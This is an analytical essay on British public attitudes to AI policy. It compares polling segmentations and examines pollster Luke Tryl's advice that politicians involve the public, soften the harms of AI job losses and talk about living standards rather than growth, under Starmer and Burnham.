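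Policy questions are a better test of the groupings, but respondents mostly agreed on the main one. When they had to choose, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, and only 10% preferred to trust companies to manage safety voluntarily. Even Market Optimists strongly supported greater government powers. Respondents were much more divided on sharing anonymised NHS data with private companies, with 48% against and 41% in favour, so a grouping that predicted their answers to that question would be more useful.

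Diffusion also argues that anxiety about AI is changing how people vote, on the grounds that voters leaving Labour are more worried about it than those who stay. But voters who have lost faith in the government may be gloomier about many things, including AI. In the same survey, 29% named the cost of living as one of the issues that mattered most to them, while the share naming AI was in the low single digits. The study ends with advice on how to build support for regulation, which is a reason to present AI as an issue that wins votes.

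Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* says on its summary page that age, income and place reveal little about someone's view of AI, but its own survey partly contradicts this. In large urban areas 30% of people were excited about AI, compared with 14% in rural areas, which supports More in Common's finding about cities. The gap was nearly as wide between ethnic minority respondents (30%) and white British ones (17%), and between men (25%) and women (13%). Cities are younger and more ethnically diverse, so these figures don't show how much living in a city matters in itself.

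More in Common defined the Seven Segments without asking about AI, so using them to compare attitudes to AI isn't circular. When two segments with opposite politics both distrust the way companies use technology, that is a real finding about attitudes to AI, and readers can compare it with the same segments' views on immigration or climate change. It doesn't prove that people's values cause their views on AI, and More in Common claims only that the segments partly explain those views.

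Diffusion's mindsets show more directly who is worried about AI, but they explain less about why. They may also go out of date sooner. The survey ended nine months before the public warnings of September 2026, which may have moved some of the Uncertain Middle towards alarm. Values usually change more slowly, although More in Common redrew its segments after five years. Asking the same people both sets of questions would show how well their values predict their views of AI.

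## How Tryl says politicians should respond

Tryl's advice to politicians on AI comes mainly from his interview with Public Finance, published on 1 June 2026. He gave the interview before the May local elections, so he was not judging Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. His remarks on AI are brief, and he phrased most of them as questions.

### The lesson of de-industrialisation

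Tryl said he thinks a lot about how to avoid the mistakes of "previous waves of technological change and de-industrialisation". De-industrialisation is the long decline of mining and manufacturing, which left many British towns without their main employer. He asked how politicians could bring people into the discussion earlier and reduce some of the harm "if we can't put the genie back in the bottle".

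Tryl didn't say which mistakes he meant. A common criticism is that the country as a whole gained from cheaper goods and newer industries, but help for the places that lost out was late and too small. Avoiding that with AI would mean having retraining, income support or new investment ready before the jobs disappear, though Tryl didn't propose any of these by name.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. When a colliery closed, everyone could see which town had lost its jobs. If AI affects white-collar work first, as Tryl expects, many of the losses may be graduate posts that employers stop advertising across thousands of offices. Ministers would then find it hard to tell whom to help. Official statistics might take years to show what is happening to people, which is a reason to ask them early.

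Tryl's two questions are also in tension. Involving people is worth little if the decision has already been made, and his remark about the genie suggests that the biggest decision may have been. Many smaller ones would remain open, such as whether a council may use AI to assess benefit claims, or who pays to retrain a redundant bookkeeper. But someone who wants governments to halt the most advanced systems would say that Tryl concedes too much, even though he says "if".

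Tryl also named AI, along with an ageing population and the commitment to reduce migration, as a reason to rethink how the state works. He said this would succeed only if politicians "bring the public with" them and present the change as an opportunity. He believes people will engage with the trade-offs. Data centres would be a good test of this. The government admits that some face long waits (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Ministers could ask whether people want them built faster if they compete with new housing for land and electricity.

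Stone found that majorities favoured regulation in most of the policy trade-offs in the *UK AI Compass*, which supports Tryl's view that people are willing to choose. However, voters who prefer strict rules in a survey may still punish the government that introduces them if prices rise.

### Growth or living standards

Tryl's best-known complaint about Labour's message is about economic policy in general, not AI. Starmer had made it a national mission to achieve the highest sustained growth in the G7 group of rich countries (Breckwoldt, 2025, *What Do The Public Actually Think About Economic Growth*). Tryl told Public Finance that the focus on growth was right, but that "it was a mistake to message it to the public as growth", because people don't necessarily think growth benefits them. He would have talked about "living standards" instead.

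Growth and higher living standards don't mean the same thing. If nine households each have an income of £30,000 and a tenth has £130,000, their total income is £400,000. If AI adds £12,000 and all of it goes to the richest household, total income grows by 3% but the other nine gain nothing. A government could then claim to have kept a promise of growth but not one of higher living standards, so changing the slogan would also change the standard by which voters judge it.

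Tryl's point can reasonably extend to AI, because Starmer's government presented AI largely as a source of growth. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan, announced in January 2025, aimed to speed up the use of AI across the country. Opinium's *Public Attitudes to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* quotes the plan's goals, which were to "boost economic growth, provide jobs for the future and improve people's everyday lives". But More in Common found that growth makes "a less compelling message" for AI than improvements in services people use regularly, such as GP appointments and schools.

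The plan had a lukewarm reception. Opinium found that 29% of people supported expanding AI in the public sector and 34% opposed it. In the month the plan was announced, Survation polled 1,072 adults for the Autonomy Institute, a think tank, and asked whether they trusted Starmer to ensure that AI would benefit society as a whole. The institute's *Polling* (2025) reports that 55% did not and 35% did. Because the question named Starmer, the answers partly reflect what people thought of him, and the same policy might have done better under a more popular leader.

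### What people would put first

More in Common's technology report is the best evidence for applying Tryl's argument to AI. People rank developing "world-leading AI" below child safety, fraud, the NHS and jobs, and think the country's leaders have given it too much attention. That suggests they have noticed the government's emphasis and disagree with it.

But people can rank world-leading AI low without opposing it, just as someone can care more about shorter waits for scans than about a successful scanner industry without rejecting scanners. People usually care more about ends, such as a more efficient NHS, than about means, such as world-leading AI. A minister could reply that the NHS will improve through British AI companies, in which case the problem really would be the message. More in Common gives no percentages for the ranking, so readers can't tell how far behind world-leading AI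 came.

Some of what people want doesn't need advanced AI. Three in ten Britons say the most beneficial changes to medical services would be full access to their NHS records and simpler online booking. More in Common calls modernising public services "an easy way for the government to win over the public". People may be easy to persuade, but joining up medical records is expensive and slow, and a failed project would damage trust.

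Established Liberals, the segment closest to Starmer's agenda on technology and growth, make up only 9% of the public, but potential support is wider. The Incrementalist Left (21%) are also fairly enthusiastic about expanding technology, and Traditional Conservatives (8%) generally like the idea that it will help businesses and the economy. Together the three segments make up 38%, although not everyone in them will support the agenda. The other 62% includes Rooted Patriots, who have few strong feelings about technology and might come to support it if it saved them money.

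### What has changed under Burnham

Burnham's government has moved closer to Tryl's advice, at least in its public statements. Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now attends cabinet. Narayan told the Financial Times that the government rejects "tech boosterism" and will use regulation and other measures against "material risks" to jobs and national security. The Financial Times also reported that Burnham's team wanted a strategy based on "making tech work for people". Computer Weekly quoted that phrase in an opinion piece, which argued that Burnham might be closer to the public than Starmer was.

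The break with Starmer may be smaller than this language implies. Shortly before Burnham took office, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, citing several sources, that the new team thought the government was getting a lot right on AI. The team wanted practical benefits in public services, more of the economic gains outside London, and less dependence on the United States, but did not see AI as a priority in itself. UnHerd (2026) objected that Burnham needs growth and should say something positive about the technology sector, and asked where Britain could turn when the US and China dominate AI.

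Burnham still uses the word "growth". In his first Commons statement as prime minister, on 1 September, he promised "good growth in every postcode", as AJ Bell's *UK PM sets out plans for government in first Commons outing* reported. The phrase "in every postcode" partly answers Tryl's objection by specifying who should benefit. It also fits Tryl's support for further devolution. Tryl told Public Finance that people are much more positive about local leaders, and named Burnham as one of them. But Burnham was a mayor then, and people who trusted him in Manchester may trust him less in Downing Street.

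Burnham's plans for devolution could give more people a say over AI, but he hasn't made that connection himself. Richard Whittle, a professor of AI and public policy, observed in the University of Salford's *Expert comment* that Burnham didn't mention AI in one of his main speeches on devolution, although the approach he described might be what British AI policy had been missing. The House of Lords Library said it was unclear how far the new government would keep its predecessor's objectives, and noted that Burnham had promised a ten-year plan for later in 2026. To follow Tryl's advice, the government would have to include money or legal protection for workers who lose out in that plan.

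### The Tony Blair Institute's case for wider use

The Tony Blair Institute worries instead that Britain will use too little AI. Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) argue in *What the UK Thinks About AI* that distrust stops people from using tools that would help them, so they never see the benefits and remain distrustful. In their survey, 38% of adults cited a lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using generative AI, more than cited any other barrier. The survey is sound, since Ipsos drew its 3,727 participants from randomly selected addresses and gave tablets to people who weren't online (Ipsos, *What the UK thinks about AI*).

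The institute has a serious historical argument. Gilbert and Zandermann point out that public hostility kept the market for genetically modified crops small in many countries, despite the crops' potential to reduce hunger. Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the institute blames that decision for greater reliance on fossil fuels and higher electricity prices. If AI could diagnose cancer earlier, a similar backlash would lead to deaths, and the people harmed would never know it was responsible.

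They don't think marketing can solve this. They recommend that the government concentrate on uses people care about, such as faster medical appointments, and test AI systems in real conditions before relying on them. They also want stronger regulators, training, and public events where people can learn about AI. They think a healthy attitude to AI includes feeling able to influence how it develops, so they and Tryl say they want many of the same things.

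More recent evidence casts doubt on the idea that distrust keeps people from using AI. In October 2026, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons use AI every week and that their concerns don't appear to stop them. Distrust may instead affect how much people use it, since King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* found that many people limit their use. Jack Stilgoe, a co-author, said that technology companies often assume the people most familiar with a product will like it most, but that the findings show otherwise.

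Gilbert and Zandermann found that weekly users were about 20% more likely than average to see AI as an opportunity, after allowing for demographic differences. But if many of them liked AI before they tried it, getting reluctant people to use it might raise trust less than the institute hopes.

Tryl and the Ada Lovelace Institute would be more likely to disagree if the public rejected a use of AI. In the Ipsos survey, for example, 56% were uncomfortable with AI monitoring employees' performance as part of their evaluations. Politicians who want adoption would naturally try to improve the software and explain it better, but if the aim is to give people a say, employers may have to go without it. The institute's Octavia Field Reid takes the second approach in Pressat's *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence*, saying policymakers should make sure the adoption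 agenda "aligns with public attitudes and expectations".

### A new message or a new policy

Only some of Tryl's advice to politicians is about better wording. The table separates his comments on AI from those on government more broadly.

| Tryl's advice | Subject | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Involve people in conversations sooner | AI | A change in how ministers make policy |
| Reduce the harm of what can't be stopped | AI | New policy, with money or laws behind it |
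| Be open about difficult choices | The state, including AI | A more honest message, and choices that are still open |
| Present change as an opportunity | The state, including AI | A new message |
| Talk about living standards, not growth | The economy | A new message |

Tryl's argument on AI therefore requires a change of policy, because messaging can't retrain an accountant or pay the rent of a graduate who can't find work. He made a similar point about zero-sum thinking, the belief that one person's gain must be another's loss, saying the only way to tackle it is "for people to see that things are getting better".

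The government could accept all of Tryl's argument without abandoning growth or slowing down AI. It could still carry out most of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, provided that people had a real say and those who lost their jobs got help. His argument doesn't include a figure for spending on that help, which would probably be the hardest part to agree on.

### Whether AI moves votes

A party strategist might answer that this matters little at elections because people worry about AI but don't vote on it. AI was not among the issues people named most often when the ONS asked in June 2026 what mattered to the country, and opinion on its personal effects was mild: 36% thought AI would benefit them, 27% did not, and 37% took neither side. The strategist could also cite More in Common's own newsletter archive, which lists more than 60 issues between February 2025 and August 2026. None has AI in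 the title, although two mention energy bills.

Trying to turn AI into a party issue could even backfire. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concludes that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. British voters may react differently, but the result is a warning to any party that hopes to win support by attacking its opponents over AI.

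This could change. In June 2026, City AM described AI as an increasingly prominent issue, with politicians divided over whether to speed up adoption or address concerns about jobs, misinformation and privacy. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that majorities of progressive voters in Britain and the United States, up to 57%, see AI as harmful. Labour competes with the Greens for British progressives, so it has more to lose from an enthusiastic message than the national figures suggest.

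*The “collar flip”* (2025), by the pollster Focaldata, examined how exposure to AI varies between places and how that might change class politics. In October 2026 the company wrote a guest post, *AI as the next political divide*, for Sam Freedman's politics newsletter. Exposure will create a divide only if voters also blame AI for what happened to their jobs and see a difference between the parties on what to do about it.

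An issue can also decide a seat without mattering to most people. Suppose 45,000 people vote in a constituency and the winner leads by 1,000. If 2% of those voters, or 900 people, switch from the winner to the runner-up because of AI, the gap moves by 1,800 votes and the runner-up wins by 800. A national poll would show AI as the main concern of a tiny minority.

Tryl wants politicians to involve the public before AI becomes a voting issue. But politicians have the least reason to do this while few voters are demanding it. An open consultation at that stage would also attract mainly campaigners and companies, so ministers who wanted to hear from everyone else would have to invite people at random and pay them for their time.
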